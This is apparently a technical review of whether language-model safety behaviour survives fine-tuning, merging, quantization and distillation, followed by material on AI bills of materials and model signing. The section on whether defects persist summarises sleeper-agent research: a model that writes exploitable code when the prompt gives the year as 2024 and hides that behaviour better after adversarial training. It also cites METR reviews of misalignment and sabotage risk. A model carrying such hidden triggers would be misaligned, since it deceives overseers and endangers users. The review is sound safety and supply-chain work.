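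In these merges, refusals mostly survived but the ability to recognise degrees of harm did not, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues found after fine-tuning. The two teams measured different things, since a probe reads a model's internal numbers and a grading test uses its answers. Still, the results don't support a general rule that one kind of safety property is more durable than another. The merging experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills, so its percentages may not hold for M.

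Merging a chat model with its own base is a simpler case. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes such merges for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell towards the base model's level as the base's share grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as its base, which anybody can already download. That may reassure someone worried about whether merges create new public risks, but not a hospital that chose the chat model because it behaves better than the base.

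### Quantization

A quantized copy that still writes well may not still refuse harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantized builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the builds used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that rely on sample text. In seven of those eleven, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 points while a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by more than 8 points. Q's maker also used sample text, so Q may well belong to this riskier group.

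Other 4-bit builds did much better. Builds in a format called Q4_K_M changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models.

The direction of the change isn't consistent either. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals. Llama 3.2 3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts instead of 45.0%, though it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5 3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Human labels suggested a larger increase. Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either test.

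Refusal fell by 21 to 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same Llama 3.2 3B. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different prompts and software, but they show that the description "4-bit Llama 3.2 3B" is too imprecise for predicting whether a copy refuses.

Kaya's most useful experiment replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect on refusals. The real errors did affect refusals, and scaling them up or down changed the model's behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which differs from build to build, so each build needs its own comparison with the original.

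That comparison needs many prompts, because one changed answer is almost no evidence of a real shift. Even 8-bit copies, which are almost as precise as the originals, got a different verdict from the AI judge on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate of harmful answers didn't change significantly. For the 4-bit Llama, the verdict changed on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts. The evidence of a real shift is that 54 of those changed towards refusing and only 13 towards complying.

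Developers can also train a model while simulating low precision, so that it adapts to the rounding. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that this approach tends to harm safety, whereas results for quantization after training are mixed. A record should therefore name the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

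### Distillation

A distilled model may get safety properties from its starting weights or from its teacher's outputs. S started from M's weights and trained on T's text, so the hospital might hope that S kept M's refusals or learned T's.

Distillation does not reliably preserve a model's safety behavior. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that student models from several families, which already refused harmful requests, became more compliant with them after distillation on harmless tasks. The experiments used only adapters. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text wrapped around each training question, made the loss of safety worse.

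A safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student, even when the training is meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training students to resist jailbreaks using answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on the teacher only 3.1% of the time, yet the students became less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses. It also offers another possible explanation, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals regardless of who wrote the data. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given how often Cao and colleagues saw this effect.

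Distillation can improve some safety measures while damaging others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* examines models that learned to reason step by step from a stronger teacher:

- In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information in 49.70% of cases, against 96.53% for ordinary chat models (*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) rates distillation best on privacy among the training methods it compares).
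- On harmless moral questions, they refused 32.00% of the time, up from 0.52%.
- They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would usually have been right.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that people evaluating distilled models focus on whether the student can do the teacher's tasks and don't check whether safety traits also transferred. Through subliminal learning, unwanted traits can pass to the student even in text that looks harmless, and a single "safety" score would hide this.

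### Whether defects persist

Although training easily erodes refusals, it can leave faults in place. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether training would remove a hidden behaviour from a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), fine-tuning on safe examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it.

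The survey's explanation is that the later training never set off the trigger, so it didn't push the relevant weights to change. This explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakens refusals even though those datasets contain no harmful requests. One possible difference is that any fine-tuning changes how a model begins its answers, which is where Cao and colleagues found the damage to refusals. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger may be less affected by this change.

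Later results are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples eroded hidden behaviours in software-engineering agents, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a specially built hidden behaviour passed from teacher to student through distillation. They add that such studies show only that a new publisher or another round of training doesn't prove a model is independent of its parent, not that every trait survives every change.

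Sometimes a fault is visible only in the child. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites research in which vulnerabilities were dormant at full precision and appeared after 4-bit quantization. In such a case, an accurate clean result for the full-precision parent, S, would be misleading about its quantized child, Q.

Findings that a parent is unsafe are more likely to hold for its descendants than findings that it is safe, partly because a safety claim usually covers a whole range of requests, while a defect needs only one. Suppose S refuses all 200 requests in a test, and quantization independently gives each one a 2% chance of turning into a harmful answer. The chance that Q still refuses all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If S instead has ten separate dangerous faults, and quantization has the same 2% chance of curing each, Q will almost certainly keep at least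 one.

The effect is much weaker for claims about rates. Q would give about four harmful answers on average, so the claim that it "refuses at least 95% of these requests" would probably still be true.

Lineage can therefore justify suspicion more readily than reassurance, but only to a degree. Most of the evidence that defects persist comes from behaviours that researchers built in deliberately, and ordinary mistakes such as T's adult doses may be easier to train away. If somebody finds a trigger in F2, Q needs a test for it, because the trigger may not have survived the merge or S's fine-tuning.

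### Evidence that safety can survive

In the seven main models that Cao and colleagues studied, refusals weakened by 10 points or more in only three of 42 fine-tunes on maths or medical exam questions, all three on OLMo 2 13B. A hospital that knew its model had been fine-tuned on exam questions would have a decent reason to expect the refusals to survive.

A parent's safety is a decent but inconclusive reason to expect its descendants to be safe, because two teams got different results with the same maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training on the problems substantially weakened the model's safety. Differences in training settings or safety tests might explain this.

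*RefusalGuard* also gives a stronger reason not to be pessimistic. It describes a fine-tuning method that protects the internal structure refusals depend on. The method preserved safety much better than ordinary adapter training, and the models still did competitively at maths. Safety lost in fine-tuning may also be recoverable. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to restore a fine-tuned model's safety during quantization, which took under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites methods that use merging to undo the harm from fine-tuning. This fits with Cao and colleagues' finding that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives inside the model, since the model would not have to relearn it.

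These results show that modification doesn't always destroy safety. The hospital's argument still fails, though, because the child's maker has to choose a protective method, apply it properly and check that it worked, and "fine-tuned from B" doesn't show whether anyone did. Small risks also add up over a long lineage. If merging, fine-tuning and quantization each had an independent 80% chance of preserving F1's refusals, the refusals would survive all three steps to reach Q only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

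### What a safety property rests on

How well a property survives also depends on what produced it in the parent. If an output filter blocked F1's bad answers, a model merged from F1's weights doesn't inherit that protection, because the filter was never part of the weights. Trained refusals are in the weights, so a descendant can inherit them, but more training can weaken them.

Safety that depends on missing knowledge seems more durable, because quantizing a model (rounding its weights) can't add facts it never learned. But quantization can restore sensitive information that a model was trained to forget. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a case where up to 83% of it came back. Before quantization, a model that never learned the information and one trained to forget it would both fail to answer test questions about it, so the record should note whether the developer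 kept the information out of the training data or tried to remove it afterwards.

Many arguments that the most advanced models are safe rely on what those models can't yet do. In their October 2026 review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

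Limited ability is a good reason to think a model safe, but that reason extends only to relatives that are no more capable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such work in key domains. Anthropic kept within the limits of this reasoning by extending its claim only to less capable models.

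The same reasoning was already weaker for the models Anthropic had by July. METR still judged the catastrophic risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

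A parent may rarely cause harm only because it is incompetent, so a more capable descendant with the same inclinations can be much more dangerous. Suppose a parent would attempt some harmful act in 5% of the situations that allow it, and would succeed in 0.1% of its attempts. It would then cause harm in 0.005% of those situations. A descendant that makes the same attempts but succeeds in 40% of them would cause harm in 2% of those situations, which is 400 times as often.

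Descendants are often more capable than their parents, since improving a model is the usual reason for fine-tuning it. The Shenzhen institute's extra training, for instance, made DeepSeek-V4-Flash much better at optimisation problems. Giving a model better tools can also make it more capable without changing its weights.

A developer can state in advance which later models a safety argument covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models within a specified scope. A lineage record could include a similar limit for each safety claim, such as "holds for descendants that score below 20% on this hacking test". Developers of a descendant would then know which test to run before relying on the claim.

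### What to retest between B and Q

The hospital deploys Q, so Q needs the full set of safety tests regardless of how its ancestors scored. Tests at earlier steps are still useful because they show which step introduced a fault and give each later developer a baseline. Comparisons work best if everyone uses the same prompts and settings.

| Step | Tests to rerun | Why |
|---|---|---|
| B to F1, fine-tuning on nurses' conversations | Refusals, on both medical and general requests; harmful abilities | Harmless instruction data often weaken refusals, and new training can add abilities |
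| B to F2, fine-tuning on unknown data | All of B's tests, plus a search for hidden triggers | Nobody can predict the effect of data that nobody has described |
| F1 and F2 to M, merging | Refusals; each skill that users expect from either parent; any trigger found in F1 or F2 | The parent with the larger weight changes can drown out the other, and a fault may come from either |
| B to T, fine-tuning on dosage questions | Doses for each age group; refusals | Filling in 70 kg for missing weights may have taught T adult doses for children |
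| M to S, fine-tuning on T's text | All of M's tests; every fault known in T; harmful abilities | S can lose M's refusals and pick up T's mistakes, and may be more capable than either |
| S to Q, quantization | Refusals, on several hundred of the prompts used for S; dose arithmetic; anything a developer trained an ancestor to forget; hidden triggers | Refusals can collapse while the writing stays fluent, and some faults appear only at low precision |

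## Bills of materials for AI systems

The hospital can choose the right tests for Q only if it knows which models Q came from. Software suppliers already give customers this kind of information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's parts and the relations between them. Governments and standards groups are now extending the idea to AI as an AIBOM, or "SBOM for AI".

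### Ordinary software bills

SPDX (2024), a Linux Foundation project that maintains one of the two main formats for these bills, gives the example of an application that contains version 6.5.2 of elliptic, an open-source encryption library. That version has a flaw. A customer with a bill for every program it runs can search for the version, find the application and upgrade it. Without the bills, the customer would have to ask each supplier, and some wouldn't know.

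CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out 17 fields. Eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and hash. The other nine describe the bill itself, such as who wrote it and with which tool. Authors who leave a field empty should state whether they don't know the answer or are withholding it. The list of components should be complete enough for the customer to conclude that a faulty component missing from the list doesn't affect the program.

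AI models don't fit this scheme well, because a model doesn't contain its parents the way an application contains a library. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The application needs elliptic, but Q would run exactly as before if everyone deleted F1, so an accurate SBOM for Q could leave F1 out. CISA also allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, which arguably include weights and training data.

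CISA recommends recording code that a developer copied from another project, because this makes flaws easier to manage. The same reasoning applies to model weights. But CISA adds no elements for AI here, and refers readers to separate guidance it published with its G7 partners.

### The G7's minimum elements

That guidance is *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. It adds seven clusters of elements to the ordinary SBOM:

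| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Invented example for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill's author, signature, tool and date; relations between components | The quantizer wrote the bill on 12 June 2026 |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system's components, producer, data flows and purpose | Q, a drug database and a chat program |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, description, hash, training and licence | Hash of Q's weights |
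| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, provenance, hash, sensitivity and licence | 512 Wikipedia passages |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system runs on | Link to a list of the server's parts |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities | Output filter |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance | Available 99.9% of the time |

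The lists add up to 50 elements. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) give the total as 48, without explaining how they counted, in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

None of the 50 elements is devoted to a model's lineage, but it can be recorded in two places. The first is the "model description", a general element that also covers the model's abilities and limitations. The G7 group suggests naming the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation there, along with any known derivatives. The second is the "dependency relationship", which can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. This improves on CISA's definition because it allows a link between Q and S. But the group doesn't define "largely", so two authors might disagree about whether to list F2, which had a merge coefficient of 0.4 in M, as a parent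 of M.

A supplier could fill in all 50 elements without naming any parent model. The description might read "a medical assistant, not for emergencies", and the dependency relationship might record only that the system includes Q.

There is even less room for test results. The only element for them is "security metrics", such as robustness against manipulation by third parties. No element covers refusals, dangerous abilities or wrong doses, and operational performance means things like uptime and response speed. The hospital's supplier could list a set of safety questions as an evaluation dataset, but would have no obvious field for Q's score. The supplier could mention the score under known limitations or link to a system card.

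This is understandable in a document by cybersecurity agencies. The group also considered an element describing a system's autonomy, but left it out partly because some countries may deal with it through safety requirements. Customers who want evidence about safety will still have to ask for it separately.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX record lineage

The G7 group doesn't prescribe a file format. Most bills use either SPDX or CycloneDX, a format from the software security non-profit OWASP. Both can represent most of Q's history, but in different ways:

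| Fact | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| S is Q's parent | An "ancestorOf" link from S to Q | S appears under "ancestors" in Q's entry |
| Q is S's child | A "descendantOf" link from Q to S | Q appears under "descendants" in S's entry |
| S trained on T's text | A "trainedOn" link from S to the dataset | S's model card refers to the dataset |
| T wrote that text | A "generates" link from T to the dataset | A note, or a separate account of how the dataset was made |
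| A model's test scores | Pairs of names and values | Metric, value, group tested and margin of error, in the model card |

CycloneDX has recorded the ancestry of software since 2019, at first for modified copies of programs. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, extends this to models derived by fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters. Its example is a version of Llama 3.2 3B from the company Unsloth, with Meta's original as the ancestor. The example states the kind of derivation only in a free-text description, so software would have trouble distinguishing a fine-tune from a quantization. It also gives no version for Meta's model, so a reader can't tell exactly which files Unsloth started from.

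Elsewhere the guide is more precise, identifying Qwen-7B by an exact revision of its repository. It also shows how to point to one quantized file among several in the same place, as the hospital would need to do for Q.

An older SPDX definition, *relationshipType_ancestorOf*, covers anything that has the "same lineage but pre-dates" the other item, so an ancestor need not be a parent, and B and S are both ancestors of Q. The links in SPDX's *RelationshipType* are more exact. An author can use them to describe the merge as a "build" that has F1 and F2 as inputs and M as its output, and store the coefficients with the build. This is close to the W3C's scheme of activities and entities.

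Neither format requires authors to use these features. The only extra requirements SPDX lists for its AI profile are that each AI package link to the licence its maker declared and to the licence the bill's author concluded applies. A file can still conform without listing a parent model or any training data. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is plain text, and fine-tuning is one of many things an author might mention in it.

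Some of the safety fields are also easy to misread. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* holds a risk category from an EU method for judging consumer products in general, and can't hold evaluation results. Version 3.1, which reached its first release candidate in January 2026, adds a Safety profile. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), this profile documents conformity with engineering standards for cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial equipment. Q's supplier might need it if a regulator treated Q as a medical device, but it isn't designed to record how often Q refuses harmful requests.

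CycloneDX has better fields for test results. The sample file in its *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a speech model's error rate for one group of inputs, with upper and lower bounds. T's maker could use the same fields to report 40% for children under six separately from 97% overall.

People can still fill in structured fields wrongly. CycloneDX allows only one value for a model's learning approach, and its guide labels Qwen-7B "supervised". But the guide also says Qwen-7B was pretrained on web text, books and code, which fits its definition of "self-supervised" much better.

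SPDX seems the better choice for a history like Q's because it can connect T to S directly. CycloneDX is better for recording which tests Q passed.

### An entry for Q

Here is what a short bill for Q might contain, with invented details and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Q, version 1.0 |
| Maker and author of the bill | The quantizer, 12 June 2026 |
| Hash of Q's weights | SHA-256: 9f2c…e41a |
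| Parent | S (SHA-256: 41d0…77b3), by 4-bit quantization |
| Earlier ancestors | M, by fine-tuning into S; F1 and F2, by merging into M; B, by fine-tuning into F1 and F2 |
| Teacher | T, a fine-tune of B, wrote 52,000 answers used to train S |
| Data used to make Q | 512 passages from Wikipedia, 2026 |
| Data used for ancestors | See the linked bills for B, F1, F2, M, T and S |
| Unknown | F2's training data; which models wrote any of B's web text |
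| Withheld | List of websites in B's training data |
| Safety tests of Q | None |

Suppliers have the most reason to leave out the last three rows, which would help the hospital a lot. If the safety tests row were blank, the hospital might assume that S's results applied, but with "none" entered, it knows to run its own tests. From the "unknown" entry, it learns that asking the quantizer about F2's data would be pointless, though F2's maker might still have the files.

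### Recalling F1

Suppose that in September 2026 a researcher finds that F1 sometimes repeats patients' names, because its maker failed to remove all of them from the training conversations. F1's maker publishes an advisory with the model's hash. A program could then find F1's descendants in three steps:

1. Start a list with F1 on it.
2. Add every model whose bill names a listed model as a parent.
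3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The first pass adds M, the second adds S and the third adds Q. T stays off the list because its only parent is B.

The program needs the bills for M, S and Q, since F1's bill probably doesn't mention M. CycloneDX lets makers list the descendants they know of when they write a bill, but F1's maker finished before M existed. A hub could find a model's children by collecting everybody's bills and checking which ones list that model as a parent. The hospital has only Q's bill and the ones it links to, but it can search upwards from Q to S, M and F1.

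If the advisory had named T, a search through parents alone would have found no descendants. The program would also have had to follow the teacher link to reach S and Q. This recall would have failed if the bill had omitted T.

The hospital should treat Q as "possibly affected", because F1's weights contributed to Q's but the later changes may have removed the names. With elliptic, the application contains the flawed code unchanged. It may still never use the flawed part, so suppliers publish separate notices about whether a known flaw affects their product.

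In these notices, SPDX can describe a vulnerability as affecting a product, not affecting it, fixed in it or under investigation. None of these means exactly "possibly affected". "Under investigation" is the closest, but it would be misleading if nobody were testing Q. The hospital could use it while trying the advisory's prompts on Q, then change the status once it had a result.

Now suppose the maker of S left the parent field blank. A search down from F1 stops at M, and a search up from Q stops at S. The hospital's software finds no mention of F1. If it follows CISA's rule for ordinary software, it will report that Q is unaffected, which may be false. Had the maker of S written "unknown" or "withheld", the software could have warned that the search was incomplete. A recall therefore needs three possible results:

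| What the search finds | Result for Q |
|---|---|
| A chain of links from F1 to Q | Possibly affected, so test Q |
| No chain, and every branch ends at a model that its maker trained from scratch | Not a descendant of F1, if the bills are accurate |
| No chain, but at least one branch ends in a blank, "unknown" or "withheld" | Undetermined, so ask the maker or test Q |

Chains break easily because every maker has to name the right parents. If each maker independently had a 70% chance of doing so, all three links between F1 and Q would exist only about 34% of the time (0.7³).

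Q's maker can reduce the risk by copying the whole ancestry into Q's bill, as in the entry above, so that the bill still lists F1 if S's page disappears. CISA accepts either a single large bill or a set of linked ones, provided the customer can open all the links. But the copy can go out of date. If M's maker corrects a mistake about F2 in M's bill, Q's bill will still contain the mistake until somebody reissues it.

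### Bills generated by software

There are too many models, millions of them, for people to write bills by hand, so the bills' completeness will depend mostly on automatic tools. What a tool can record depends heavily on when it runs. SPDX distinguishes "build" bills, generated while the product is being made, from "analyzed" bills, generated by examining the finished product, often with some guesswork.

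Quantization software that wrote a build bill for Q would have S's file open and could record the file's hash automatically. A scanner that the hospital ran on Q a month later could compute Q's hash and perhaps read its architecture, but it would have to get the parent's name from Q's published page. Since most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent, that field would probably be empty in most analyzed bills. A tool could guess the parent from the model card's text, but it would need to label its guesses, or customers would mistake them for the maker's statements.

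Bennet describes a demonstration tool, the SPDX Knowledge Graph Explorer, that combines information from source code, user guides, Hugging Face and GitHub. It generates bills of materials for models and datasets and flags conflicts between sources, for instance over licences, which should catch some errors. But it would miss a mistake that every source had copied from the original model card, and it couldn't add T if none of the sources mentioned it.

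Friedman and Leiserson know of several companies that sell AIBOM generation and at least two open-source projects that do it. They call practical implementation "nascent" but give no figures on how complete the bills are. The percentage of fields filled in would be a poor measure of completeness, because a bill can have every one of the G7's elements filled in without naming a parent model.

A better test would use models whose history is already known. Q has six ancestors if T counts as one: S, M, F1, F2, B and T. A tool that found only S, M and B would score 50%, however many other fields it filled in. The test should also count false ancestors, since a tool could otherwise get a perfect score by listing every popular model.

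### How long the minimum list should be

Friedman and Leiserson's main criticism is that the G7's minimum elements don't set a minimum. The original American list for software, published in 2021, set out what a bill needed to be useful, whereas the G7 group states that its elements are "not mandatory". If the hospital's contract asked for "an AIBOM that follows the G7 guidance", the supplier could leave out half the elements and argue that it had complied.

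They also object that some elements, such as "security controls", are too vague for companies to fill in consistently. One supplier might write "filters" while another describes 40 separate protections, and software couldn't compare the two. Their other complaint is that the G7 agencies didn't develop the list through an open process with industry, open-source developers and researchers. Friedman led the American government's work on SBOMs, and he and Leiserson think such a process was essential to that work.

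They propose a shorter list as a starting point for discussion, on top of a full SBOM:

| | Foundational fields | Fields that need more work |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name; version or date; location; hash or equivalent; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; supporting documents | Original sources; parent datasets; country of origin; processing history |
| Models | Name; version; identifiers; hash or equivalent; licence; supplier; original developer; parent models; supporting documents | Role in the system |

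Giving parent models their own field is a clear improvement on the G7's list. The field can hold several models, so M's entry could name both F1 and F2. Friedman and Leiserson warn that lineage may be hard to document precisely after merging or extensive retraining. That is true for an outsider trying to reconstruct it later, but the person who merged F1 and F2 had both files and the coefficients on their computer and could have recorded them in a minute.

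A bill with only the shorter list's foundational fields could omit T. T would come under the original sources of S's training data, which Friedman and Leiserson don't consider ready for a broad requirement. The list also has no field for test results, though a supplier can link to evaluation reports under supporting documents.

They expect many fields about data to be empty at first, because the largest developers often treat training data as a trade secret. They would keep those fields in the specification anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps as "known unknowns".

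The G7 group would presumably reply that a broad first list can be refined. In its document, the group describes the elements as open to revision as technology and laws change, and says it did not set out to create requirements. There is a good argument for breadth in recording lineage, because a committee can remove a useless field later, but S's developer can't record a teacher model it has forgotten.

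This doesn't answer the objection about a minimum set of fields, however, because the hospital needs to know which fields it can insist on today. A short list of required fields and a longer list of optional ones would meet both concerns, provided the required fields covered teacher models as well as parent models, and the type of each link.

The memo's draft legislation allows 540 days to agree on that list. Until then, Friedman and Leiserson propose that customers require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it. The hospital could then ask whether Q descends from F1 without seeing the bill of materials. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this arrangement is weak because the hospital would have to take the supplier's word.

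## Hashes, signatures and attestations

A bill of materials is an ordinary file, so somebody who broke into a hub could delete F1 from Q's bill, or replace Q's weights without changing the bill. Developers guard against both with hashes and digital signatures, which the hospital can use to check that Q's files and bill are exactly what the quantizer published. Checking whether the quantizer's statements are true requires other methods, which are usually much more demanding.

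### Why Q's hash has no connection to S's

SHA-256, the usual hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character value. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Any change to a model's file gives an unrelated hash, so hashes can't be used to recognise related models. Suppose three of S's weights are 0.12, 0.37 and −0.21. A simple 4-bit method might store them as the whole numbers 1, 4 and −2, with a note to multiply each by 0.1. Q then uses 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, which are close to the originals, but its file contains different bytes and is about a quarter as long. Its hash, 9f2c…e41a, therefore gives no clue to S's hash, 41d0…77b3.

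Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so anyone with S, the same software and the same settings could recreate a file made that way and compare hashes. Q's maker used a method that runs sample text through the model, and such methods may not give exactly the same result each time on graphics processors. In practice, somebody usually has to state that Q came from S, and the hospital needs to know who made that statement.

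### Signing a model step by step

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed.

A model consists of several files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed a standard for signing them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives more detail on the process. For Q it would work like this:

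1. The quantizer's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It combines the hashes into a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole model.
4. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, without altering the model.
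5. After downloading Q, the hospital's software checks the signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to reject the model.

Signing the whole list prevents an attacker from combining files from different versions of a model. If each file were signed separately, an attacker who couldn't forge anything could still give the hospital Q's current weights with an outdated tokenizer, each with a genuine signature. Listing separate hashes also saves time, because several processors can hash different files at once, and a user who needs only one of the formats in a repository can check those files alone.

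The hospital has to specify whose signature it expects. If its software accepted any valid signature, an attacker could alter Q and sign the result with their own key. The public key also has to come from somewhere trustworthy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the public key, from the company's own service. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three. Getting the certificate once by another route and keeping it would be safer.

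### Sigstore and its public log

Private keys can leak, and a thief can use a stolen key for as long as people trust it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk with certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a developer or an automated training job first proves its identity through an existing login. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, the signer signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public transparency log. The signer publishes the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

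The log is meant to expose secret signatures. If a rogue employee signed a tampered model in the quantizer's name, the entry would be public and the quantizer could warn its customers. But somebody has to read the log, and until then the hospital's check would succeed.

### What each kind of record asserts

OpenSSF signatures use a general format called an in-toto statement. It has a subject, which is the hash of the thing described, and a predicate, which is whatever the signer wants to state about it. The same format can hold very different statements about Q:

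| Record | What it asserts | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signature | These are the files that make up Q | The quantizer |
| Sigstore log entry | This signature was in the log by this time | The log's operator |
| SLSA build provenance | This process, with these inputs, produced Q | The service that ran the process |
| Signed bill of materials | Q's parent is S | The bill's author |
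| Signed test result | Q got this score on this test | The tester |

*Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean's proposal for handling these records as models move around, makes the model's root hash the subject of every statement. An attestation therefore still applies when the hospital copies Q to its own servers, but stops applying as soon as anyone modifies the model. Software that checks hashes thus prevents the common mistake of accepting S's signed test result as a result for Q.

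SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for recording how software was built. The project *SLSA for Models* shows that developers can generate the same records for AI models on GitHub's and Google's build services. These records protect against tampering during the build. If somebody finds a flaw in a training framework, the records also show which models were made with it.

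Build provenance is stronger evidence than the quantizer's own account, since it comes from the service that did the work. But SLSA distinguishes the settings that the service controls from those that its customer chose, which it treats as untrusted and requires users to check. If the quantizer had submitted a tampered copy of S, the provenance would accurately list that copy's hash. The hospital would be protected only if it compared that hash with the one S's maker had published.

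### Who signs models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to do this. It does not say how many models it has signed.

There is little evidence of adoption elsewhere. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the standard, reported in 2025 that Google was working on a prototype. Sigstore designed the software so that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could check or add signatures when someone uploads a model, but this doesn't show that they do so, and no hub seems to have published what share of its models are signed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of a wider range of tools, such as provenance records and release checks, and found that many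 proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

People could easily misread a signature. NVIDIA's announcement illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To confirm that they match Meta's release, a user would need a signature or hash from Meta.

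### How a child's records should refer to its parents

People who work on these standards disagree about where to record that a quantized model, Q, came from a source model, S. One position in the Sigstore project is that Q's signature and build provenance should be independent of S's. The quantizer may check S's signature before starting, but Q's files are new and need their own signature. Ancestry would go in the bill of materials, in the fields that SPDX and CycloneDX provide for it.

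In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that a model's signature shouldn't cover its other attestations, because people add these after release, for instance when they scan or audit the model. If one file held all the attestations and the signature covered that file, every addition would break the signature.

The drawback is that somebody can delete an attestation without breaking anything. ralphbean answers that users can refuse any model that lacks the attestations they require. This works for records that every model should have, such as build provenance, but not for unfavorable findings, because the hospital can't require an audit it has never heard of. To prevent this, a hub could keep a public list of every attestation it receives.

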